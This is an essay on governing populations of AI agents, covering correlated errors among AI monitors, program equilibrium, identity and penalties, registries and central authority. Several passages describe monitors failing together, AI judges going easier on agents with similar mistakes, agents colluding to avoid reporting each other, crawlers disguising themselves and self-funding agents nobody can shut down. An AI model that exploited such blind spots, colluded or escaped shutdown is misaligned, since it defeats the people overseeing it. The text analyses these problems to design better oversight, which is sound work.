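Suppose three AI monitors check every transaction and each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, the chance that a violation escapes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half the time the monitors share one fate: all three catch the violation or all three miss it, with the same 10% chance of a miss. The other half of the time they are independent. The chance that all three miss a violation becomes

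0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505, or 5.05%.

Out of 10,000 violations, 505 now escape instead of 10. Each monitor still misses 10%, so testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the problem. Adding monitors would hardly help, because the misses they all share would still let 5% of violations through.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that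 AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after controlling for accuracy. An AI monitor may therefore be most lenient towards agents that make the same kinds of mistakes it does.

The closest real counterpart to the three monitors is a panel of nine models from seven families, which Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

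effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human judges would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. That comparison is biased in people's favor, because the right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 human annotators.

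An obvious remedy is to use monitors from different developers, but this may achieve little. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of violations and their errors have correlation *r*, both miss

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a more general version of this formula to study 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. For two monitors that each miss 10%, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each monitor's miss rate to 8% instead would do about as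 much.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen cases are few, and some might reflect mistakes in the answer key rather than in the models. Still, an operator who relies on several monitors should measure how often all of them miss the same violation.

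Different models may also give similar answers when there is no right answer, though researchers dispute how similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. The average similarity between different models' answers was 71% to 82%, on a measure where answers to unrelated requests scored 10% to 20%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will score as similar on this measure. In their tests, 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 80%. The original study's pairs scored above 80% two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Neither team collected human answers for comparison.

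Agents that make similar plans could do more harm than agents that only use similar metaphors. For example, every trading agent might decide to sell at the same sign of trouble.

### Commitments that neighbours cannot make

Similarity also helps developers, because when they find a fault in one copy of an agent, they can look for it in all the others and often repair them together. They can also test a rule on copies before applying it to the agents at work. Fixed message formats can limit what agents tell one another. Logs can preserve far more than witnesses remember, but they don't prevent harm if nobody reads them in time, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

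Most unusually, agents might be able to read one another's code before they act. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, without talking, and will never meet again.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

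In a variant of the game, each owner submits a program that reads the other program and then chooses. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both owners submit it, each gets 3. An owner who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other owner's CliqueBot then defects. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither owner can gain by replacing only their own program. This equilibrium doesn't depend on reputation, future meetings or fines. The code determines what the program will do, unlike a promise to cooperate, which a person can break.

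CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that one extra comment in the code makes two otherwise identical copies defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyse a sturdier program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It defects if it finds none, so no opponent can exploit it.

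Two programs that each cooperate only if they can prove the other will cooperate do end up cooperating, provided that they can search through long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of cooperation would bring about cooperation, then it can prove cooperation. The programs' code meets this condition, so both find the proof and cooperate. By the same logic, two programs that cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting, even though their rule sounds friendlier.

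Readable code does not guarantee a fair bargain. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is an arrangement in which A's program defects at random half the time and B's program cooperates anyway. A then averages 4 and B 1.5, which B accepts because refusing would bring only 1. The owner who can commit first, or who cares less about a breakdown, may therefore take most of the gains.

Transparency can also help agents collude. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models agents that should report each other but would both gain by keeping quiet. They colluded more when they had more information about each other. Designers might therefore let trading partners read each other's code but hide the monitors' code from the agents being monitored.

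No one can prove much about a large language model, but the model can write a short program to act on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict which would always cooperate with a cooperative partner. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and newer ones may do better. When agents wrote and revised their own programs, they soon relied less on reading code and more on simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move. In a simulation where successful types spread, a population of agents instructed to deceive could be as stable as a cooperative one.

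These experiments had only two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that with more players, a program that predicts the others by running them can set off a growing number of nested simulations. Program equilibrium replaces the enforcer of a promise, but an institution still has to certify that the code on display is the code that runs.

### Rules at machine speed

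The fishers at Alanya took about a decade to work out their rota. People who try a rule once a day for ten years get about 3,650 trials. Agents that interact every ten seconds would reach that number in about ten hours, so they could compare many rules in a week if software can score the results. Effects on people take longer to appear. For example, a pricing rule that slowly drives small shops out of business might look excellent for months.

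Agents can also act too fast for people to respond when something goes wrong. If a committee met weekly, agents would complete about 60,000 rounds of such dealings between meetings. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, which Baronchelli recalls, a large automated sell order interacted with high-speed trading programs, and American share prices collapsed and then regained most of their losses in roughly thirty minutes. No assembly of users could have debated a new rule in that time. People have to agree on emergency rules in advance and let software apply them, for example by halting trade when prices move too far.

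They can also slow the agents down. A market could match orders once an hour, or require a day's notice before any agent takes a risky step. The agent in the July attack had a consultation procedure, but it allowed only 40 seconds for objections, so no monitor had time to use it. Delay costs money, so owners would need to accept it together to avoid losing business to faster rivals.

Agents could also write rules quickly, but rules that change every hour lose some of their value. In Weingast's model, subjects can resist a ruler only if they recognise the same act as a breach, and they can't coordinate around a limit that has just changed. This is a good reason to let software adjust everyday matters, such as prices and quotas, while people change the constitutional rules slowly.

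### What carries over from people

The human evidence applies best to the owners of agents. Firms that share a data centre have lasting identities, expect to deal with each other again and can lose money, much like farmers who share an irrigation canal. Ostrom's findings on clear boundaries, fair sharing of costs and accountable monitors are therefore a reasonable guide to the agreement between these firms, at least while they are few and similar in strength. The incentive to free-ride also applies to any agent that pursues its own payoff.

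Human institutions often show which questions to ask about the agents themselves, but not how to answer them. Graduated sanctions work on people partly because a first offender wants to stay in the community. An agent receives a warning as more text to process, and whether it changes later behaviour may depend on the model and the wording. Designers should still ask how to treat a first offence, but they cannot assume that what worked for Valencia's irrigators will work for agents. They should also ask who should monitor, since a downstream neighbour has an independent view and a reason to watch, while a second copy of the same model may lack both.

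Some arrangements, such as groups whose members read one another's code or change their rules within minutes, have no human precedent and need new experiments. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* points out that human institutions vary along with their members and histories, while researchers can run matched populations of agents under different rules. Ostrom lacked this advantage. One useful experiment would keep the agents, the rules and each monitor's accuracy the same, vary only how often the monitors fail together, and count the violations that all of them miss. It should include agents from rival developers and agents whose owners have opposed interests, since a population of copies would leave out much of what makes self-government difficult.

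## Enforcing rules on agents that can be copied and renamed

A penalty for an AI agent's conduct has to fall on its owner, or on something the owner has put at risk beforehand. An owner who can easily rename an agent may be able to avoid both kinds of penalty.

### The price of a new name

To deter a violation, the expected penalty has to match the gain. If breaking a rule brings in 10 and monitors catch one violation in five, the fine must be at least 50. But if a new identity costs 5, an owner whose agent is fined can abandon the name and buy another, so the expected penalty is only 0.2 × 5 = 1. Raising the fine to 5,000 doesn't change this, and even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to 5, half the gain.

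| Arrangement | Offender's loss if caught | Expected loss | Cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 50, new identity costs 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| New identity costs 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Deposit of 45, new identity costs 5 | 50 | 10 | 5, plus the use of 45 |
| Owner liable for 100, traced half the time, new identity costs 5 | 100 if traced, 5 if not | 10.5 | 5 |

Honest agents get a deposit back, so it costs them less than an expensive identity. But the deposit has to grow with the damage an owner can do. If one owner runs 1,000 agents behind a single deposit of 45 and they all break the rule on the same day, the owner gains 10,000 and loses little. Similarly, an agent that can break the rule 100 times before the first inspection gains 1,000, so the penalty would have to be 1,000 even if detection were certain.

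A good reputation can also act as a deposit. If newcomers earn 2 less per job for their first 25 jobs, an agent that abandons an established name loses 50. Honest newcomers also lose this amount. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Friedman and Resnick showed that this distrust of newcomers is wasteful but necessary when pseudonyms are cheap. Their alternative is a free pseudonym that its holder cannot replace.

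If each party is allowed only one identity, someone has to enforce that limit. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. The computer scientist John Douceur showed that, except under unrealistic assumptions, preventing such attacks requires a logically centralised authority that vouches for identities. The problem is already visible on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

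Making the owner liable avoids much of this, since a person or company still owes its debts after its agent changes names. The fine must then be larger to make up for the chance that investigators fail to trace the agent, which is why it doubles to 100 in the table. The owner must also be able to pay it. A shell company with 20 in the bank can lose only 20, even if a court orders more. Liability therefore works best with compulsory insurance or a deposit, at least when an agent could do more damage than its owner could pay for.

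### Who does the punishing

Someone must also impose the penalty, and in the four-player contribution game every player would prefer that someone else do it. Experiments with people suggest that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, though punishment can also backfire badly.

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports an experiment in which 84 people chose between a group with sanctions and one without over 30 rounds. Gürerk first published it with Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in 2006, and researchers later adapted it to give language models the same choice. In the first round, only 36.9% of participants chose sanctions, and they earned less than the others because they spent so much on fines. But from the fifth round, generous contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the other group, and by the end nearly everyone had joined the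 sanctioning group. Across all rounds, people in the group without sanctions contributed only 14.4% of their tokens.

About 15% of the participants started this by contributing a lot and paying to fine those who didn't. Most people who moved to the sanctioning group then began fining others immediately, although they would have earned more by letting others do it. In a later version with rewards but no fines, cooperation declined. Participants could not escape a fine by changing names, because it came out of their earnings in the same round.

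People also punish those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a ten-round contribution game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four, and each could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member. In some cities, students who had contributed at least as much as the person punishing them were fined about as heavily as free-riders. Average contributions ranged from 29% of tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston, and were lower where students punished cooperators more. The option to punish raised contributions in only 11 of the 16 cities.

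Revenge probably explains part of this. The students did not know who had fined them, but they could guess that it was someone who had contributed more. Punishment of cooperators was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against behavior such as tax evasion. The correlation covers a small number of places, but it counts against the idea that private punishment can simply replace courts where courts are bad. Herrmann and colleagues see their results as a further reason why modern states discourage revenge and punish centrally.

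Punishment by peers would probably be riskier among commercial agents. If a penalty takes 1 unit from the punisher and 3 from the target, an owner could use it to harm an honest competitor, and an owner with a thousand identities could do so a thousand times.

The alternative is pool punishment, in which members pay a third party, such as a sheriff, to punish for them. This costs money even when nobody cheats. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) found that most people still chose it, provided that the sheriff also punished those who contributed to the common project but not to the sheriff's pay. Similarly, in a mathematical model by Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), described in *Sanctions as honest signals*, pool punishment is stable only if those who don't pay the sheriff are also punished, unless paying also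 serves as a signal to others. A market for agents could meet this condition by charging every transaction a small fee for enforcement.

Centralising punishment may matter less once people have agreed on what they owe each other. In experiments where players could move between groups and first agree on a norm, peer punishment worked as well as an elected judge, but groups with a judge did better when players had no chance to agree on a norm. A market of agents from many owners should therefore probably publish exact duties before it lets anyone punish breaches, and leave punishment to a body that can be voted out.

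### A judge without a police force

Medieval merchants faced a version of the identity problem when they traded with strangers from distant towns. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how these merchants could keep their contracts without a state to enforce them.

In the model, a private judge keeps a list of merchants who have refused to pay damages. Before a deal, each merchant pays a small fee to ask whether the other is on the list. Anyone who skips this step loses the right to sue, so everyone has a reason to pay the fee. A merchant who loses a case and refuses to pay goes on the list, and then no one will deal honestly with them. If an honest deal is worth 9 at each fair and the judge awards damages of 20, refusing saves 20 now but loses 9 at every later fair, so a merchant who expects at least three more fairs will pay the damages.

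This design is attractive for agents because a program can check a list in milliseconds and the judge needs no power to seize anything. But it works only if those on the list can't easily change their names. A merchant who owed 20 would have no reason to pay if he could return to the next fair under a new name for 5.

The history is also a weaker example of order without a state than the model suggests. In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, the legal historian Emily Kadens (2012) argues that medieval merchants did not have a uniform, universal law of their own making and relied heavily on local customs, legislation and courts. The model shows that a judge without a police force could support trade under the right conditions, but in Champagne, where the model is set, the counts appointed wardens who policed the fairs and enforced contracts.

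### Registries and ratings in 2026

The closest modern equivalent of the judge's list is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which went live in January 2026. It specifies separate registries for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains up to 13 May. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use.

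| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score across 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

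The registry's only defence against fake reviews is a ban on owners rating their own agents, which an owner can evade by opening another account. Reviewers don't need to have bought anything. The software also accepts almost any number as a score, so a single review of about −155,000 would lower the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero. On Base, the median agent had received about $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a fake review. In the deterrence condition, the gain is therefore small, but the penalty is close to zero.

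The flags are indirect evidence because Xiong and colleagues marked reviewers as linked when the same account had first funded them, and one account can fund people with no other connection. The standard's designers also never meant anyone to rely on the raw average. They expected other services to choose which reviewers to trust, but those services had not appeared. An agent's identity is also a token its owner can sell, so a buyer may be able to acquire a good record without earning it.

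*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, with similar findings. The paper argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, its software version, the tasks it may perform and evidence of what it has done before, rather than being only a name or an account.

Cheng and Friedman proved that someone with enough identities can always game a rating system that treats all identities alike, but that some systems that start from the viewer's own contacts can't be gamed this way. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 66 million agent payments worth $6.1 million. Its system rates a seller by following past payments outward from businesses the buyer already trusts. A thousand fake customers who praise a fake seller count for little unless real payments connect them to those businesses. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers,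 manipulating a rating cost 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarity between buyers.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest agents can lose to fake identities, rather than trying to prevent the identities themselves. Agents extend one another a fixed amount of trust, and each payment uses some of it up. If honest agents have extended 100 in total to accounts an attacker controls, they can lose at most 100, whether the attacker has ten identities or 10,000. Approving a payment costs roughly $0.04 to $0.21. The payments Ramji and colleagues studied averaged about $0.09, so this protection makes sense mainly for larger purchases. Both systems leave an honest newcomer without contacts in much the same position as a fraud.

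Card companies have an easier task because a bank usually knows who holds the card. Visa and Stripe have launched payment schemes for agents similar to Mastercard's, and these schemes rely on an identity system that governments and banks built for people. Agents outside them have no widely trusted issuer of credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because without a central provider nobody can notify everyone who might rely on them. Designers can make credentials expire quickly, but that works better for short tasks than for agents that run for months.

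Shared incident reporting is further behind. Reid and colleagues found that organisations generally don't share the faults they discover internally, so others have to discover the same faults again. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends reporting mechanisms, standard agent IDs, liability rules and insurance, but these are still proposals. A common reporting channel might have helped OpenAI learn sooner that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

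### Who writes the protocols

Someone also has to decide what a registry records and how agents address each other. *Sustainability by Design in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares how these decisions are made for ERC-8004 and for A2A, a protocol Google launched in 2025 to let agents from different developers exchange tasks.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, but eight companies, including Google, hold all the seats on the committee that governs the protocol. A disputed change needs 51% of the votes, so five of the eight companies must agree. Independent contributors cannot join the committee during its first 18 months. Anyone can propose a change to ERC-8004, and a proposal advances if nobody sustains a serious objection. The ERC-8004 registries went into service while the text was still officially a draft.

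ERC-8004 and A2A differ less in practice than their charters do. A small core did most of the talking in both, and about a third of ERC-8004's participants and nearly half of A2A's were isolated or on the margins. Wang and Zhang also cite a study of 21 organisations run by token-holders' votes, 17 of which were each effectively controlled by fewer than ten participants. Open entry gives outsiders a useful right to object, but most won't have the time to use it.

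Neither process gives anyone the power to punish an agent. Groups that dislike a change to ERC-8004 can copy the code and start a rival registry, much as a penalised agent can start again under another name. Being able to leave protects these groups from a majority's bad decisions, but it also means the registry can't keep an owner who prefers laxer rules from leaving.

### robots.txt

Since 1994, website owners have used a voluntary rule for software, a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. The file cannot stop a program that ignores it, and a program can identify itself by any name its operator chooses. The rule worked fairly well while the main automated visitors were search engines, which sent readers to the sites and had reputations to protect.

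AI companies often want a site's text without sending readers back to it, so they have more to gain from ignoring robots.txt than earlier crawler operators did, while the penalty has stayed near zero. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and that some types of AI crawler rarely checked the file at all. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising crawlers as an ordinary browser on sites that had barred its declared crawlers. Perplexity disputed this. If Cloudflare was right, Perplexity escaped the rule with almost no effort, by changing the name its crawler gave.

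The voluntary rule failed where it was most needed, and site owners have increasingly turned to intermediaries that can block traffic. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Blocking is much stronger than a request, but it centralises some of the enforcement in a private company that nobody elected and makes that company the gatekeeper for a large part of the web.

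### No owner to find, or no way to stop the system

Liability depends on investigators being able to find an agent's owner and on the owner being able to stop the agent. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, describe systems that fail one or both conditions. An anonymous person might take a freely available model, run it on rented hardware that hides its workings and give it its own cryptocurrency account. If the agent then defrauds someone, there may be nobody to sue. Hu and Rong call this problem the accountability gap.

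Their other case is the incapacitation gap, in which the authorities find the responsible person but cannot stop the system. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides the origin of payments. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. Hu and Rong also describe Spore.fun, whose AI agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create offspring once their tokens are worth enough. It has produced five generations of agents, and the people who launched it cannot switch them off or seize their money.

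A proposal by Arbel and colleagues would give such agents a company with human owners, so that a court can hold someone responsible. This helps with the accountability gap but does little to stop a program the owners can't control, because fining them doesn't halt it.

Hu and Rong conclude that governments should rely less on instructing people and more on constraints built into the infrastructure. But their own example suggests that instructing people still has some effect. Government sanctions sharply reduced the money flowing through Tornado Cash because exchanges and other intermediaries complied, although the code remained in place. An agent that pays for its own computing also depends on others to earn money and buy hardware time, so authorities may still be able to reduce its gain even if they cannot raise its penalty. This works less well against an agent that has already saved enough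 to run for years, or whose suppliers are as anonymous as it is.

Built-in constraints also shift the enforcement problem to whoever designs them. Hu and Rong accept this, and require the designs to be legitimate, transparent, open to challenge and free of domination. People have to meet these requirements, so someone must still have the authority to enforce them.

### What needs a backstop, and what it could do to the strongest

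Much of this enforcement does not need a central authority. Buyers can rate sellers through their own contacts, markets can hold deposits, and a private judge can settle small disputes between parties who want to keep trading. A central backstop seems hard to avoid for four other functions.

- **Vouching for identities.** Several issuers could share the work, as states do with passports. They would need a common rule about whose credentials to accept, and a way to expel an issuer that sells them to anyone.
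- **Collecting from owners who refuse to pay.** Beyond the deposit, this takes a court that can seize property.
- **Making everyone fund enforcement and report incidents.** Each owner would rather let the others do it.
- **Stopping a failure that crosses platforms.** As Reid and colleagues point out, no single operator can do this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after halting other people's business.

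None of these requires an authority that directs agents' everyday activities, although the power to halt every platform comes close to a sovereign's.

These measures all work only if the enforcers can take more from an offender than the offence is worth. They may be unable to do this to the owner of the most capable agents. If breaking a rule would win control of a market worth 10 billion, and the chance of detection is one in five, the deposit would have to be 50 billion. A state can also seize a data centre or imprison a director, but only if the owner is within its reach and the state does not depend on the owner's agents to run its police and courts.

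Other firms could also refuse to deal with the offender. Suppose the strongest owner earns 20 a year from each of five partners, and a violation is worth 50. At least three partners must threaten to leave for a year to deter it. Each partner that leaves gives up its own profit, so each would prefer that others leave instead. Citizens face the same coordination problem with a ruler in Weingast's model, and a clear public rule helps here for the same reason. The threat's strength depends on how much the owner still needs from other people, such as chips, electricity, customers or permission to operate. A boycott would not deter an owner whose agents could supply all of these.

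## Where central authority has done better

A central backstop is worth its risks only if it does better than the separate centres would without it. The most convincing evidence comes from rivers and forests, where researchers could study the same place as its borders or its officials' incentives changed.

### New county borders along Brazil's rivers

A local government has less reason to stop sewage that a river will carry beyond its borders. Suppose a sewer costs a county 30 and prevents damage worth 100 downstream. If the river still has a long way to run through the county, perhaps 80 of that damage falls on the county's own residents, so the sewer is worth building. Near the point where the river leaves, only 20 falls on them, so the county doesn't build it. A government that covered both sides of the border would build the sewer in either place.

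Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, tested this idea in Brazil, where splits raised the number of counties from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. They tracked pollution at the same monitoring stations as borders moved around them, because borders often follow towns or terrain, which could make comparisons between rivers misleading. They used 5,989 readings of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of sewage and similar waste.

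Each extra county border between two stations raised pollution by 3%. Pollution also rose by 1.5% to 3% with each kilometre closer to the river's exit from the county. A typical county split added one border and cut the distance to the exit from 6 kilometres to 3. Lipscomb and Mobarak calculate that this raised pollution at an average station by about 9%, from 3.5 to 3.9 milligrams per litre. Water above 4 milligrams per litre is considered unfit for recreation.

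Counties that split may have differed from those that didn't, but the pattern was absent in the years before a split. It was also absent for pollution from soil erosion, which a county can't easily steer towards its neighbour. Water officials told the researchers that counties let settlements without sewers grow near the new exits. Satellite images fit this account, showing slightly faster growth in night-time lights there.

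The study measures the harm from extra borders. It doesn't measure the benefit of national rule, because the larger county that existed before a split was still a local government. Brazil has also tried a remedy without a central authority, using committees of governments, water users and citizens' groups from a whole river basin. Where there was no committee, pollution rose by 2.1% per kilometre towards the border, compared with 0.3% where there was one. The difference is not statistically significant, since only 339 readings came from places with a committee, and Lipscomb and Mobarak call the result suggestive.

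The United States offers a more direct comparison between national and local control, because states can take over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, estimated that free-riding by these states worsened water quality by 4%. Hatfield and Kosec, in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, similarly found that American metropolitan areas with more local governments had dirtier air. By contrast, most of the benefit of a police patrol stays in the neighbourhood that pays for it, which may be part of why small police departments did well in Ostrom's studies.

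### Indonesian districts that competed to sell timber

Competition for the same customers gave Indonesian districts a different reason to do harm. After President Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesia gave its district governments much more power, including day-to-day control over logging. Districts then began to split, and their number on the main forest islands rose from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008.

Burgess, Hansen and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics*, measured forest loss from satellite images because official figures leave out most illegal logging. Provinces gained districts at different times, so the researchers could compare them. Each additional district raised a province's rate of deforestation by 8.2% and lowered the local price of wood by 3.3%.

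The fall in price suggests that the districts were competing. Suppose a load of timber costs 40 to fell and sells for 100 minus the number of loads on the market. A district that controls the whole forest does best by permitting 30 loads, which sell for 70 each, for a profit of 900. If two districts share the forest, each does best by permitting 20. Together they sell 40 loads at 60 and make only 800, because each ignores how its extra timber lowers the price the other gets. The single district permits less felling to protect its profit, and saving trees is a side effect.

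Deforestation also rose in zones where all logging was illegal, so a change in official policy cannot explain the whole effect. The confusion of setting up new offices cannot fully explain it either, because the effect grew over time instead of fading.

The result depends on loggers needing permission from only one district. Burgess and colleagues note that if trucks had to pay every district they passed through, more districts could make logging more expensive and reduce it. The same distinction matters for AI agents. If any one of ten registries can admit an agent to a market, the registries have a reason to compete by lowering their standards, whereas requiring approval from an additional independent body makes entry harder.

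Central control under Suharto didn't protect forests well either. The forestry ministry gave most of the logging concessions, covering about 69 million hectares, to a few conglomerates with close links to the regime's leaders. The study compares having more districts with having fewer, all after Suharto left power, so it doesn't show that the old ministry did better.

### Pollution targets and promotion in China

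In China, the central government changed local leaders' incentives. Provincial leaders had been promoted mainly for economic growth, and they had little reason to clean water that was about to leave the province. Before this reform, chemical oxygen demand, another measure of waste in water, averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre at stations on provincial borders. This was about 70% higher than at stations inside provinces, according to the American Economic Association's *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015).

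The five-year plan that began in 2006 set targets for this measure and made leaders' careers depend on meeting them. Downstream provinces could also report upstream ones to the central government. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, compared changes in pollution at border and interior stations, which removes any improvement that both shared. Across 499 stations, pollution fell by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders than in the interior.

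*Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013), an earlier version of the study, found that pollution fell faster where the Communist Party secretaries on both sides of a border were 60 or younger and could still hope for promotion. Local governments also control where factories go. Pulp and paper accounted for only about 2.5% of industrial output but almost a third of industry's discharge of the targeted pollution. After the reform, new paper mills opened further from the border stations but no further from the interior ones.

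The improvement was narrow. Lead, mercury and phenol, which are more dangerous to health but had no targets in the plan, did not fall faster at the borders. UChicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes a related study in which local officials enforced water rules on the firms that the central government tracked and let the others keep polluting. Because the central government ran the monitoring stations, local officials would have had trouble falsifying the readings, but they could still neglect pollution it didn't target or track.

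The comparison is also tilted towards central authority, because Chinese provinces had no forum for bargaining over their rivers and the political system discouraged them from creating one. The reform did better than free-riding, but it might not have done better than a working basin committee.

### Smallpox

Smallpox had to be eliminated in every country, because any country that failed could reinfect the rest. The disease was still spreading in about 30 countries in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it. If each of 30 countries had a 95% chance of eliminating smallpox, and their chances were independent, all 30 would have succeeded only about one time in five. Finding the countries most likely to fail and helping them is therefore an unusually clear task for a central body.

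The WHO set standards for the smallpox vaccine, arranged testing, collected reports of cases and sent supplies and advisers where they were short. National governments ran the vaccination programmes. One of the most important ideas came from a field team in eastern Nigeria in late 1966. The team, which included the American doctor William Foege, didn't have enough vaccine for everyone, so it searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. The method worked, the WHO promoted it elsewhere, and other countries adapted it. In India, workers searched house to house and offered rewards for reports of new cases. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

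No controlled comparison shows what would have happened in the same decade without the WHO. Smallpox was also an easier target than most diseases. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise and one dose of vaccine gave long protection. The WHO had launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up that aim in 1969, so central coordination was not enough by itself. The WHO also could not force any country to take part.

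### AI agents with a central coordinator

Developers make a small version of the choice between a centre and peers whenever they give several agents one task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, they debated as peers. In the third, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. The fourth had both a coordinator and some contact between peers. The researchers tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks and gave every arrangement about the same total amount of reasoning.

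| Share of tasks solved | One agent | Central coordinator | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In a sixth set, command-line tasks, a coordinator lowered the score from 34.4% to 27.8%.

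Financial analysis gained from coordination because the work can be divided. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings, and the coordinator combines what they find. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. A coordinated team might assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone can already see. The team then uses much of its reasoning on messages between agents.

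Averaged over all six sets, a team with a coordinator solved 46.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than debating peers (47.7%) or a single agent (46.6%). Agents that worked separately, without communicating, solved only 37.0%.

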